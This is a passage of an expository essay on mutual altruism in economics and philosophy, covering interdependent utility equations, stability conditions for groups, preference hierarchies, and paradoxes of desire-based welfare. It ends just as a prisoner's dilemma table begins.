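In the third example, there is exactly one solution, but it makes no sense. Suppose each person gives the other's utility a weight of 2. The formula then gives

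u_A = −(x_A + 2 × x_B) / 3.

With private payoffs of 6 and 3, Ann's utility is −4 and Ben's is −5. These numbers satisfy both equations, since −4 is 6 plus twice −5, and −5 is 3 plus twice −4. But if Ann's private payoff rises from 6 to 7, her utility falls from −4 to about −4.33, and Ben's falls too. The solution therefore implies that both would be better off with less food, even though the original equations describe two people who enjoy their food and wish each other well.

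Pearce explained the problem by tracing a change through the system. If Ann's private payoff falls by 1, her utility should at first fall by 1. Ben's utility then falls by 2, which lowers Ann's by a further 4, and so on. He wrote that "this downward spiral does not converge", so it doesn't lead to the negative solution. Jamison gives the same example with private payoffs of 1 for each person. The equations give both a utility of −1, but under repeated substitution their utilities grow without limit, as each gets happier and happier thinking about the other. This is one of his reasons for defining utility by repeated substitution, which gives no answer here instead of a wrong one.

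In *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989), the economist Theodore Bergstrom poses a puzzle about a couple whose utilities depend on each other. Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. Each wears a "hedonimeter", or pleasure meter, which the other can presumably read. Suppose each meter shows its wearer's enjoyment of the spaghetti plus twice the reading on the other meter. The only readings that satisfy this rule go down when either of them eats more, so the model, taken literally, implies that they love each other so much that they dislike spaghetti.

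A utility function is supposed to represent someone's preferences, and these utilities represent two people who would rather go hungry. If Romeo and Juliet like spaghetti, the equations with a weight of 2 describe them wrongly, so we shouldn't conclude from them that intense love makes people dislike food.

### How much can two people care?

When two people have constant care coefficients, whether the system makes sense depends on the product ab. The table shows the results for different coefficients when Ann's private payoff is 6 and Ben's is 3. A person with a negative coefficient is spiteful and wants the other to have low utility.

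| a | b | ab | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Does repeated substitution settle? | Does a higher private payoff for Ann raise her utility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 6 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 24 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 4 | −1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No solution | No solution | No | No solution |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −4 | −5 | No | No |

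Repeated substitution settles if ab is between −1 and 1. But a higher private payoff for Ann raises her utility whenever ab is less than 1, even if ab is a large negative number. If a is 2 and b is −1, Ann adores Ben and he resents her. Then ab is −2, which meets only the second condition. The equations have a sensible solution, but repeated substitution swings further from it each round. A rise of 1 in Ben's utility raises Ann's by 2, which lowers Ben's by 2, which lowers Ann's by 4.

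*Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) uses the weaker requirement, ab < 1, for most of its results. It also gives a reason for wanting the stronger one, |ab| < 1. If Ann and Ben slightly misjudge each other's utilities and keep correcting their estimates, the errors will shrink only if the stronger requirement holds. This matters if the utilities are feelings that respond to each other over time, because an unstable solution then describes a state that the couple will almost never be in. If the utilities only represent preferences, nobody has to go through the rounds of substitution, so ab < 1 is enough.

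Both requirements allow Ann to care intensely about Ben. She can give his utility a weight of 2, provided that he gives hers a weight of less than one half. Some other conditions in the literature are stricter. Jamison's proof that repeated substitution settles assumes that both weights are between −1 and 1. Ray and Vohra call a system *coherent* if it has exactly one solution and is bounded. A system is bounded if recalculating everyone's utility once always reduces the largest distance from zero, provided that distance was large enough to begin with. Heifetz and colleagues point out that boundedness rules out a system in which Ann's weight on Ben's utility is 2, even if his weight on hers is only 0.25.

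That system fails the test only because of the units. Suppose we measure Ben's utility in units a third as large, so that all his numbers triple. Ann's coefficient drops from 2 to 2/3, and his rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Their preferences haven't changed, but the system is now bounded. The product ab is 0.5 in both versions, so it is a better guide than either coefficient alone.

The weight someone gives to another person's utility can also vary. In a curved system, this weight is the slope, meaning how much Ann's utility rises relative to a very small rise in Ben's. With the square roots, both slopes are 0.5 at the solution where both utilities are 1, so near that solution the couple behave like Ann and Ben with coefficients of 0.5. But the slopes exceed 1 when utilities are below 0.25, which allows another solution at 0. Simon and colleagues show that if a system has a solution at some outcome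 and the product of the two slopes there isn't 1, we can write both utilities in terms of private payoffs for all outcomes close to it. Heifetz and colleagues rule out a second solution further away by requiring the product to be less than 1 everywhere. Even then, a curved system might have no solution at some outcomes.

Heifetz and colleagues also give an example in which people's attitudes depend on what they do. Each person chooses a number between −1 and 1, and their care coefficient is half of that number, so choosing a positive number makes them sympathetic and choosing a negative one makes them spiteful. The product of the two coefficients is always between −0.25 and 0.25, so there is a unique and stable solution whatever they choose.

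### Chains and larger groups

Suppose Ann gives half weight to Ben's utility, Ben gives half weight to the utility of his friend Cara, and Cara cares only about herself. Cara's utility is then her private payoff, x_C, and we can work backwards along the chain:

u_B = x_B + 0.5 × x_C

u_A = x_A + 0.5 × x_B + 0.25 × x_C.

If Cara's private payoff rises by 4, Ben's utility rises by 2 and Ann's by 1, even if Ann has never met Cara. Simon and colleagues call this effect, which requires at least three people, a provocative trait of these models.

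Spite also passes from one person to another. If Ben disliked Cara and gave her utility a weight of −0.5, Ann's weight on Cara's payoff would be −0.25. Ann has nothing against Cara, but she would want Cara to do badly because it would please Ben. Anyone who objects to this has a reason to care about Ben's private payoff rather than his overall utility.

One-way concern is harmless at any strength because it creates no loop in which someone's utility depends on itself through other people's. A father can give his baby's utility a weight of 10, and as long as the baby gives no weight to his, we can calculate the baby's utility and then the father's. The same is true of the *assistance game*, a model from AI research in which a machine receives the same payoff as the person it helps, since the person's payoff doesn't depend on the machine's.

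For larger groups with loops, it is easier to write the care coefficients in a square table, or matrix, called J. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that person i gives to person j's utility, and the diagonal is zero. If u is the list of everyone's utilities and x the list of private payoffs, then

u = x + Ju, so (I − J)u = x and u = (I − J)⁻¹x.

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and (I − J)⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes multiplication by I − J. Its entries are the weights each person ends up giving to everyone's private payoffs after we follow all the chains and loops. For the friendly version of the chain, these weights are as follows.

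| | Weight on Ann's private payoff | Weight on Ben's private payoff | Weight on Cara's private payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cara's utility | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Checking each pair of people doesn't guarantee that a group is well behaved. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all give each other's utilities a weight of 0.6, and each has a private payoff of 1. For any pair, the product of the weights is 0.36, which would be fine if they were alone. But each person's utility is 1 plus 0.6 times the utilities of *two* others, so if u is the utility they share, u = 1 + 1.2u. The solution is −5, and raising everyone's private payoff would lower it further. With weights of 0.4, each person's utility would be 5.

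Economists have used three main conditions to rule out such results.

A matrix I − J has a *dominant diagonal* if we can choose a unit for each person's utility so that each person's weights on everyone else, ignoring minus signs, add up to less than 1. If three people each put a weight of 0.4 on each of the other two, each person's weights add up to 0.8, so the matrix has a dominant diagonal. If the weights are 0.6, they add up to 1.2, and no choice of units brings everyone's total below 1.

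The *spectral radius* of J is the factor by which an error grows or shrinks per round of repeated substitution in the long run. More precisely, it is the size of J's largest eigenvalue, a number by which J stretches some particular list of utilities. Repeated substitution settles from every starting point if and only if the spectral radius is below 1. For two people, the spectral radius is the square root of |ab|.

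The matrix I − J is a *P-matrix* if the determinant is positive for the whole group and for every smaller group within it. A determinant is a single number calculated from a matrix. For two people, the determinant of I − J is 1 − ab. For three people, we start with 1 and subtract the product of the coefficients around every loop. There are three loops of two people and two loops of three people, one in each direction. With weights of 0.6, the result is

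1 − 3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ = −0.512,

so the group fails.

Heifetz and colleagues interpret the P-matrix condition as "non-explosive mutual affection". If we change some or all of the utilities, keep everyone's dinner the same, and then let everyone recalculate, the condition guarantees that at least one person whose utility we changed will recalculate a smaller change or one in the opposite direction. If two lovers give each other a weight of 2, raising both utilities by 1 makes each of them recalculate an increase of 2, so neither dampens the change. If Ann adores Ben and he resents her, the same change makes Ann recalculate an increase of 2 but Ben a decrease of 1, so Ben dampens it.

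| Condition | What it requires of two people | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant diagonal | \|ab\| < 1 | Repeated substitution settles, even if we reverse the sign of any coefficient |
| Spectral radius below 1, also within every smaller group | \|ab\| < 1 | Repeated substitution settles |
| P-matrix | ab < 1 | There is at most one solution, and a higher private payoff raises a person's own utility |

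Any group that meets a condition in the table also meets those below it. The first two differ only when there are at least three people and some of them dislike others. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara sit in a circle, and each gives a weight of 0.55 to the person on their left and −0.55 to the person on their right. Each person's weights add up to 1.1 in absolute value, so there is no dominant diagonal. But the spectral radius is about 0.95, because the effects of affection and dislike partly cancel as they pass around the circle.

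If nobody dislikes anybody, all three conditions are equivalent. They then match the Hawkins–Simon condition, which comes from the study of industries that use each other's products. For example, coal mines use steel, and steel mills use coal. These industries can supply the public only if producing a ton of coal uses up less than a ton of coal, counting the coal used to make the steel and so on. Similarly, people who care about each other need to get some of their utility from something other than each other's utility.

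The size of a group can matter as much as how strongly its members care. Simon and colleagues describe volunteers who care about their group's success but not directly about each other, and the group's success depends partly on how happy its members are. Suppose each volunteer gives the group's success a weight of 0.5, and the group's success gives each volunteer's utility a weight of 0.1. Each member then adds a loop with a product of 0.05, so ten members contribute 0.5 in total. With twenty members, the total reaches 1 and the equations no longer have a unique solution. A larger group therefore needs smaller weights, which it would have if success depended on the members' average happiness.

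### Caring across generations

Because a family may continue through endless generations, Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, extended the theory of dominant diagonals to infinitely many people. He also developed the theory of *two-sided altruism*, in which people care about both their parents and their children. Miles Kimball had formulated this theory earlier, as had Hajime Hori and Sadao Kanaya.

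In the one-sided case, suppose all parents give their child's utility a weight of 0.5. A mother's utility is then her own private payoff, plus half of her child's, plus a quarter of her grandchild's, and so on. She therefore cares about her distant descendants, although the only other person's utility in her equation is her child's. This endless sum has a finite total if private payoffs stay within fixed limits.

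With two-sided altruism, each generation's utility affects its neighbours' and comes back. Suppose everyone gives a weight of 0.4 to their parent's utility and 0.4 to their child's, with one person in each generation. These weights add up to 0.8, so the matrix has a dominant diagonal. If we solve the system for a line of generations that is endless in both directions, a person's utility is

5/3 × (own payoff + 1/2 × payoffs one generation away + 1/4 × payoffs two generations away + …).

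People behave as if they valued their child's private payoff half as much as their own, even though their care coefficient is only 0.4. The extra weight comes from the loops, because a child's good fortune also pleases the grandchild, which pleases the child further.

### What is left after solving the equations

The solution for two people was

u_A = (x_A + a × x_B) / (1 − ab).

The right-hand side is the *reduced form* of Ann's utility function, in which her utility depends only on private payoffs and not on anybody's utility. Since these payoffs depend on who gets what, the reduced form is an ordinary utility function over outcomes. Bergstrom's 1999 paper studies when a system determines such functions uniquely. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom 2004) summarises the result. Under reasonable conditions, if each person's utility depends on their own private utility and on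 everyone else's full utility, we can also write it as a function of private utilities alone.

We can simplify Ann's reduced form even further. When ab is less than 1, dividing by 1 − ab only multiplies her utilities by a positive number, which leaves her preferences unchanged. So her preferences are those of someone with the utility function

x_A + a × x_B.

Someone with this utility function values Ben's private payoff directly and doesn't care about his utility. Ann makes exactly the same choices as that person. The loop between her and Ben makes her utility numbers larger but doesn't change her choices.

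The last portion of curry would add 0.3 to Ann's private payoff if she ate it, or 0.2 to Ben's if he did. If both care coefficients are 0.5, then under the full system Ann's utility rises by 0.4 if she eats it and by about 0.13 if Ben does. If she instead values Ben's private payoff directly, her utility rises by 0.3 or 0.1. In both cases she prefers to eat the curry herself, and she gains three times as much as she would if Ben ate it. Ben would also rather have it himself, since under the full system his utility would rise by about 0.27 if he ate it and by 0.2 if Ann did.

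Simon and colleagues emphasise that mutual altruists can disagree in this way. In their model, two people who care about each other's utility, including the other's care for them, have the same utility function only if their private payoffs are equal for every possible outcome. Mutual care can still prevent some disagreements. If the curry were worth only 0.1 to Ben, both he and Ann would want Ann to have it.

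Ben's care coefficient, b, has also disappeared from Ann's preferences, so her choices are the same whether he loves her, ignores her or mildly dislikes her, as long as ab stays below 1. This is true only with two people. If Ann, Ben and Cara all give each other's utilities a weight of 0.4, Ann behaves as if she valued each friend's private payoff at two-thirds of her own. The weight is higher than 0.4 because Ben's good fortune pleases Ann directly and also pleases Cara, which pleases Ann again.

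Different systems can therefore induce the same preferences, and Bergstrom (1999) identifies which ones do. The systems in the table give different utilities when the private payoffs are 6 and 3, but Ann and Ben make the same choices in all of them.

| Ann's equation | Ben's equation | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_A = x_A + 0.5 × u_B | u_B = x_B + 0.5 × u_A | 10 | 8 |
| u_A = 0.5 × x_A + 0.5 × u_B | u_B = 0.5 × x_B + 0.5 × u_A | 5 | 4 |
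| u_A = x_A + 0.5 × x_B | u_B = x_B + 0.5 × x_A | 7.5 | 6 |

This weakens the commenter's objection about self-reference, because anyone who dislikes the loop in a well-behaved system can rewrite the system without it, and no choice will change. The same fact also weakens the opposite claim, that Ann's choices could show that she values Ben's utility. A behaviourist, who identifies preferences with choices, would see no difference between valuing his utility and valuing his private payoff at the same rate.

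A mentalist can reply that the two Anns have different reasons, and that we could tell them apart if Ben's feelings changed. Suppose Ben gives half weight to Cara's utility. One Ann values Ben's utility and therefore gives Cara's private payoff a weight of 0.25. The other values Ben's and Cara's private payoffs directly, at 0.5 and 0.25, and makes the same choices. If Ben stops caring about Cara, the Ann who values his utility will stop caring about her too, while the other Ann will still want her to do well. The reduced form describes Ann's preferences as long as everyone's care coefficients stay the same, but it doesn't show how they would change if other people's preferences changed.

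We also can't always go in the other direction, from direct concern to a loop. In a version of the spaghetti story by Heifetz and colleagues, Romeo and Juliet have two plates of spaghetti between them, and each person's private payoff is the square root of the amount they get. Suppose Romeo's care coefficient is 2 and Juliet's is 0.25. He would most like her to have 1.6 plates, and she would most like to have about 1.9. Both prefer either of these divisions to one plate each. Romeo's utility is 6 and Juliet's is 2.5 with one plate each, compared with about 6.3 and 2.8 when Juliet has 1.6 plates.

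Suppose that Romeo and Juliet each value the other's private payoff at twice their own. These preferences are coherent, and the utility functions x_R + 2 × x_J and x_J + 2 × x_R represent them. But to get the same preferences from utilities that depend on each other, both care coefficients would have to be 2. Their product would then be 4, and the equations would describe two people who hate spaghetti. Changing the units doesn't help, because the product stays the same. Two people can each put the other first, but we have to describe them as caring about each other's private payoff rather than each other's utility.

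## Can preferences about other people's preferences be defined without a circle?

When we solve the equations for Ann's and Ben's utilities, we assume that both have utilities and work out only the values. But a utility function represents preferences over outcomes, so the equations are meaningful only if we can say what Ann and Ben are ranking. This is easy when they care only about dinners, but harder when each cares about what the other prefers.

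### Whose outcomes come first?

The economist who interviewed Ann began with a list of five dinners and asked her about gambles among them. Every representation theorem likewise starts from a fixed set of options. An outcome has to describe everything the agent cares about, so if Ann cares what Ben prefers, "soup for Ben" is incomplete. We need to distinguish "Ben has soup and prefers soup" from "Ben has soup and would have preferred curry".

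Ben's preferences, though, rank *his* outcomes. If he cares about Ann's preferences in turn, his outcomes have to describe her ranking. Listing either person's outcomes then requires already having the other's list, so the economist can't begin the interview with either of them.

We avoided this problem in the equations by assigning utilities to one dinner at a time. It returns when we ask what it means for Ann to give Ben's *utility* a weight of 0.5, and not just his private payoff. To find out from her choices, an economist would have to change Ben's preferences while keeping the dinner the same. For example, they might ask how much Ann would give up for Ben to like soup more, on an evening when he is having soup anyway. For that question to make sense, the outcomes Ann chooses between must describe Ben's preferences as well as the dinner.

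### More rankings than outcomes

A counting argument shows that no set can contain every possible outcome if those outcomes include one for each way Ben could rank the set.

Ben can rank two outcomes in three ways, because he can prefer either one or be indifferent. He can rank three outcomes in 13 ways and four in 75. A set of three outcomes is therefore too small to include a different outcome for each of its 13 rankings, and adding outcomes widens the gap because it adds even more rankings.

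Infinite sets don't help either, as an argument of Cantor's shows. Call any collection of outcomes a *wish list*, and suppose that Ben prefers everything on his list to everything off it and is otherwise indifferent. Suppose also that for every wish list, our set contains a separate outcome in which Ben has that list. Some of these outcomes are on the list that Ben has in them, and others aren't. Make a new list of all those that aren't. By assumption, Ben has this new list in one of the outcomes. If that outcome is on the new list, then it's on the list Ben has in it, so it shouldn't be there. If it isn't on the new list, then it should be. Either way we get a contradiction, so the set can't contain an outcome for every list.

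Every list gives a different ranking, except that an empty list and a list of everything both leave Ben indifferent among all outcomes. Counting those two lists as one doesn't change the result, as long as there are at least two outcomes.

The argument rules out only a set that contains *every* ranking of its own members. Preferences about preferences are still possible if we limit which preferences people can have.

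### Building preferences in levels

Economists avoid the circle by defining preferences one level at a time. Suppose Ann and Ben are going to share either curry or soup.

- At level 1, each of them ranks the two dishes, without taking the other's preferences into account.
- At level 2, each ranks combinations of a dish and the other person's level 1 ranking. Ben might like having curry with an Ann who prefers curry, but like having soup better if soup is what she prefers.
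- At level 3, each ranks combinations of a dish and the other person's level 2 ranking, and so on.

Each level refers only to rankings we have already defined. The levels also have to be consistent with each other. For example, if Ben prefers curry to soup at level 2 whatever Ann's tastes are, he can't prefer soup at level 1.

No level has to contain rankings of itself, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. Level 1 has three possible rankings, so level 2 has six combinations to rank. There are 4,683 ways to rank those six, so level 3 has up to 9,366 combinations.

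A complete description of Ben in this system is an endless list of rankings, one for each level. Economists call this list his *type*. Ann might care about his whole type, not just its first few levels. The set of types would then have to include rankings of types, and the counting argument would apply again unless we restricted those rankings.

The usual restriction is a form of continuity. In a simple version, if two possible types for Ben agree on enough levels, Ann must treat them almost alike. She couldn't care about Ben only on condition that he is kind at infinitely many levels, because no finite number of levels would show whether he is. This restriction leaves far fewer possible preferences, so there can be enough types to cover them. Similarly, if heights can jump freely, there are more ways to assign a height to each point on a line than there are points. If the heights must form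 an unbroken curve, its heights at the fractions determine the whole curve, and there are no more such curves than points.

The economists Larry Epstein and Tan Wang built hierarchies of preferences in 1996. The agents in these hierarchies need not maximise expected utility, but their preferences must meet regularity conditions that work like continuity. Alfredo Di Tillio later showed that milder conditions are enough, chiefly transitivity and another form of continuity. Both constructions mainly describe people's beliefs about each other's preferences, and we can infer those beliefs from their bets, as in Savage's theory. Neither construction requires anyone to care what other people prefer.

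Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi, in *Interdependent Preferences and Strategic Distinguishability*, use a hierarchy for people whose preferences depend on one another's. They start with each person's preferences among lotteries when nothing is specified about anyone else. They treat two types as different only if there is some game in which they are guaranteed to behave differently in equilibrium, and so ignore differences that could never affect behaviour.

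An example in the slides *Strategic Distinguishability* shows how much can be lost. Each of two people has either a low or a high type, and an object's value to each person depends on both types. The table compares two descriptions of the situation.

| Own type | Other's type | Probability × value, one description | Probability × value, another description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 5/9 × 18 = 10 | 1/2 × 20 = 10 |
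| Low | High | 4/9 × 45 = 20 | 1/2 × 40 = 20 |
| High | Low | 4/9 × 45 = 20 | 1/2 × 40 = 20 |
| High | High | 5/9 × 72 = 40 | 1/2 × 80 = 40 |

In one description, people think the other person is probably like them, while in the other they learn nothing about the other person's type from their own. Both descriptions give the same products and therefore the same preferences, as the two descriptions of Ann did in Jeffrey's theory.

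Defining preferences in levels also excludes some patterns that sound clear. Suppose there are two kinds of people, and each kind cares only about its own. At the lowest level, people of both kinds care about some people and not others. At the next level, people of both kinds care about some of the people who fit that description. The two kinds have the same description at every level, so caring only about one's own kind can't distinguish them. The pattern could be defined if the kinds also differed in some other way, such as by wearing different badges.

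Gul and Pesendorfer (2016), in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, describe each person by observable characteristics, such as a badge, together with a personality. They give a condition under which a collection of such descriptions corresponds to part of a single standard space of types. They also use their framework to distinguish true generosity from strategic generosity, which people show to get something back.

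### When my concern for you depends on yours for me

For many purposes we don't need a whole hierarchy. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, describes each person's character with a single number between −1 and 1, which is positive for altruists, zero for selfish people and negative for spiteful ones. Let c_A be Ann's number and c_B Ben's, and let x_A and x_B be their private payoffs, which are simply amounts of money in the experiments. Ann's utility is then

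u_A = x_A + [(c_A + λ × c_B) / (1 + λ)] × x_B.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much people's concern for others depends on what those others are like. If λ is 0, Ann treats everyone the same, and if it is 1, Ben's character affects her concern for him as much as her own character does.

| Ben's character | Ann's weight on Ben's money | Ben's weight on Ann's money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (altruistic) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
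| 0 (selfish) | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| −0.8 (spiteful) | 0 | −0.4 |

Ann is altruistic, but if Ben is spiteful enough, she doesn't care about him at all. If Ben is merely selfish, he has some concern for Ann because she is altruistic. Ann's utility depends on Ben only through his money and his character number, and we can specify both without mentioning her, so the definition isn't circular.

The formula still allows Ann's concern to depend on the concern that Ben actually has for her. Let w_A be her weight on his money and w_B his weight on hers, and suppose that each weight is a mixture of the person's own character and the weight they get in return:

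w_A = (1 − λ) × c_A + λ × w_B

w_B = (1 − λ) × c_B + λ × w_A.

If we solve these equations for any λ below 1, we get exactly Levine's weights. In the selfish row, for example, Ann's 0.27 is the average of her own 0.4 and Ben's 0.13. If λ were 1, each person would match the other's concern, so the equations would require the two weights to be equal but wouldn't determine their value.

Levine designed the model to explain experiments such as the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Selfish responders would accept any positive amount, but real ones often reject small offers, and proposers usually demand only 50% to 60% of the money. Levine first tried a version in which λ is 0. That version can explain the rejections only if so many people are spiteful that the proposers,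 who come from the same population, would have demanded more than they did.

Making λ positive helps because a greedy demand is a sign of spite. Suppose a selfish responder is offered $2 out of $10 and concludes that the proposer's number is −0.8. With λ at 0.5, her weight on the proposer's money is about −0.27. Accepting is worth 2 − 0.27 × 8 ≈ −0.13 to her and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects, although she would take $2 from a stranger who had shown no spite. However, the model's baseline estimates imply that 72% of people would pay more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar.

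Another way to let attitudes depend on attitudes is to put *beliefs* into people's payoffs, as John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti did in 1989. Suppose bringing Ben a present lowers Ann's payoff by 2, while coming without one lowers it, through guilt, by 5 times the probability she thinks he gives to getting one. She brings a present if she is sure he expects one and comes without if she is sure he doesn't, so either expectation can turn out to be correct. The definitions are not circular, because they start with beliefs about what Ann will do and then add beliefs about those beliefs. Levine objects that such models are complicated and depart radically from ordinary choice theory.

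### If welfare is getting what one wants

Ann could try to avoid the circle by caring about Ben's welfare rather than his preferences. Whether this works depends on what welfare is. According to *desire theories*, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Suppose Ann and Ben each have only one desire, which is about whether the other's desire is satisfied.

| Ann wants | Ben wants | What can consistently happen |
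|---|---|---|
| Ben to get what he wants | Ann to get what she wants | Both get what they want, or neither does |
| Ben to get what he wants | Ann not to get what she wants | Nothing |
| Ben not to get what he wants | Ann not to get what she wants | Exactly one of them gets what they want, but it could be either |

When Ann and Ben wish each other well, each gets what they want if the other does. We can consistently suppose that both lives are going well or that neither is, and no other fact settles which. The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same defect, since we can call it true or false without contradicting ourselves.

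Suppose Ann wants Ben to get what he wants, and Ben wants Ann not to get what she wants. If Ann gets what she wants, then so does Ben, which means that Ann doesn't. If Ann doesn't get what she wants, then neither does Ben, which means that Ann does. This is a two-person version of the paradox "This sentence is false". *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow 2009) describes such a pair, and it would be strange if a theory of welfare implied that no two people could have these desires.

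Real people also want other things, and this often removes the contradiction. Suppose Ann wants only that Ben's life go well. Ben has a desire of strength 10 for soup, which he gets, and a desire of strength 5 for Ann to be badly off. His life then goes well whether or not Ann's does, so Ann is well off and Ben is left with 10 − 5 = 5. But if his desire for soup has a strength of only 3, the contradiction returns. If Ann is well off, Ben has 3 − 5 = −2, so his life goes badly and she is not well off after all. If she is not well off, he has 3 + 5 = 8, so his life goes well and she is well off.

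### Wanting one's own life to go badly

The same problem can arise with only one person. *A paradox for some theories of welfare* (Bradley 2007) describes Epimenides, who has two desires. His desire for an apple has strength 5, and he doesn't get one. His desire for his life to go badly has strength 10. If this second desire is satisfied, his life has a value of −5 + 10 = 5, so it is going well and the desire is not satisfied. If the desire is not satisfied, his life has a value of −5 − 10 = −15, so it is going badly and the desire is satisfied.

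Banning wishes about one's whole life doesn't solve the problem, because Bradley shows that the same circle can arise between two days. On Tuesday, a man's only desire is that Wednesday not go well for him. On Wednesday, his only desire is that Tuesday went well for him. His Tuesday and Wednesday selves are like Ben and Ann when Ben wishes her ill and she wishes him well.

Bradley finds this problem not just in desire theories but in every theory on which a person's welfare depends on whether her attitudes match the facts. He calls these *correspondence theories*. Some hedonists, for example, think pleasure is worth more if it is about something true. Suppose a pleasure of strength 10 counts double if it is about something true, and Epimenides takes such a pleasure in the thought that his life is going badly. He also has a pain worth −15. If the thought is true, his life has a value of 20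 − 15 = 5, so the thought is false. If the thought is false, his life has a value of 10 − 15 = −5, so the thought is true. We can construct similar cases for theories that value true beliefs or the completion of one's projects.

One reply borrows the idea of levels and counts only desires about ordinary things, such as apples, toward welfare. It excludes desires about one's own desires or welfare. Bradley's counterexample is a smoker who wants to stop wanting to smoke. A desire theorist should surely say that her life goes better when that desire is satisfied, and would need a reason to exclude it other than avoiding a paradox.

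A more principled restriction might work for Ann and Ben. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that we can want the same thing for different people's sakes, as when a parent wants a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Suppose only the desires people have for their own sake count towards their welfare. Then if Ann wants Ben to do well for his sake, her wish doesn't affect how well her own life is going, which breaks the loop between them. The restriction would also explain how the mother who took a second job for her daughter could get what she wanted and still be worse off. It fails only if Ann and Ben want these things for themselves, as Ben might if gloating over Ann's misfortune were part of his idea of a good life.

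### Impossible wishes or partly satisfied ones

The philosopher Chris Heathwood, who defends a desire theory, replies that everyone has to solve the paradox, whatever their theory of welfare. If someone's only desire is that none of his desires come true, then that desire comes true if and only if it doesn't. This contradiction arises without any assumption about welfare. Heathwood suggests that such a desire may be impossible, even though it seems that someone could have it, and says that whatever solves this puzzle will also solve the one about welfare.

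Bradley objects that wanting all one's desires to fail is paradoxical on any view, whereas wanting one's life to go badly is paradoxical only if a desire theory or something like it is true. A person who feels guilty about a crime can want to suffer for it, and that wish seems intelligible. Skow adds that we would also have to call it impossible for Ann to want Ben to be well off while Ben wants her to be badly off. This objection is more damaging, because each desire is ordinary on its own, and Ann could hardly lose her goodwill towards Ben just because he had formed a grudge.

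Skow's own solution is to let desires be partly satisfied. Suppose someone's other desires contribute −6 to his welfare, and he wants to be badly off with strength 10. Skow gives this wish a degree of satisfaction between −1 and 1, which falls steadily as his welfare rises. If welfare runs from −20 to 20, the degree is −w/20 when his welfare is w, so

w = −6 + 10 × (−w/20).

The solution is w = −4, where his wish is satisfied to degree 0.2 and adds 2 to the −6 from his other desires. The contradiction arose because the wish had to be either wholly satisfied or wholly frustrated, and each implied the other. If the wish can be partly satisfied, some value of w makes the two sides equal. Skow shows that the graph need not be a straight line, as long as it has no jumps.

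The same method works for two people. Suppose Ann wants Ben to be well off, Ben wants Ann to be badly off, both wishes have a strength of 10, and their other desires contribute 6 to her welfare and 3 to his. On the same scale,

w_A = 6 + 0.5 × w_B

w_B = 3 − 0.5 × w_A.

These equations have the same form as those for interdependent utilities, with care coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5. Ann's welfare is 6 and Ben's is 0. So we can also apply the algebra of mutual caring to welfare, if we accept that wishes about other people's welfare come in degrees.

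If desires can be satisfied by degrees, there is always an answer, but there may be more than one. Suppose Ann and Ben each desire only that the other be well off, again with a strength of 10. Each desire is fully satisfied when the other's welfare is 5 or more and fully frustrated when it is −5 or less, and its satisfaction changes steadily in between. Their welfare could then be 10 each, 0 each or −10 each. Skow considers a similar case, in which someone's only desire is to be well off, and suggests that there may be no fact about how well that person's life is going.

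Skow's solution also rules out an all-or-nothing desire for one's welfare to be below zero, which any welfare below zero would satisfy completely and any other level wouldn't satisfy at all. He doubts that we can tell by reflection whether our desires are all-or-nothing. Someone who hoped to run a marathon in 3 hours and finished in 3 hours and 1 minute may have got part of what he wanted, even if he believed that only 3 hours would do. This is a reasonable defence, but the theory still has a smaller version of the drawback that Skow found in Heathwood's reply.

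### Theories of welfare without the circle

According to *judgement theories*, welfare depends on what a person judges to be good for her, and her judgements must be free of contradictions. Davies (2023) explains in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* that these theories escape Bradley's paradox. Epimenides can want his life to go badly for him, but he would contradict himself if he judged it good for him that his life goes badly for him.

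Davies then gives a case that they don't escape. Pythagoras, who dislikes the number ten, judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgements about his own good came true. Exactly nine of his other judgements have come true. If this one also comes true, the total is ten, so it doesn't come true. If it doesn't, the total stays at nine, so it does. Pythagoras isn't contradicting himself, since his judgement would create no paradox if only eight others had come true. Defenders of judgement theories could exclude such self-defeating judgements, but Davies thinks they need a reason besides avoiding the paradox.

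Simple hedonism avoids all these paradoxes. If Ben's welfare consists of how much pleasure he feels, it doesn't depend on whether any of his wishes come true. Ann's happiness may make him gloomy, and her belief that he is well may make her happy, but these effects unfold over time, and at each moment there is a fact about how each of them feels. A hedonist can still be puzzled about whether Pythagoras's last judgement comes true, but, as Davies notes, the answer doesn't affect his welfare. But hedonism ranks a lifetime of pleasant illusions as highly as a real life that feels the same, and many philosophers accept correspondence theories to avoid this.

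Caring about goods such as Ben's health and freedom also avoids a circle, provided that we can tell whether he has them without asking whether his wishes have come true. Ben is free to leave the table if nobody will stop him, whatever he or Ann wants. So of the three things the LessWrong commenter cares about, happiness and freedom need not involve a circle. Fulfilment might, if it means achieving one's goals, because Ben's goal could be to stop Ann from achieving hers.

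## How does mutual caring change a game?

Once we know what Ann and Ben prefer, we can ask what they will do when the outcome depends on both their choices. Game theorists call such a situation a *game*, and the best-known example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player either cooperates or defects, and the table gives Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
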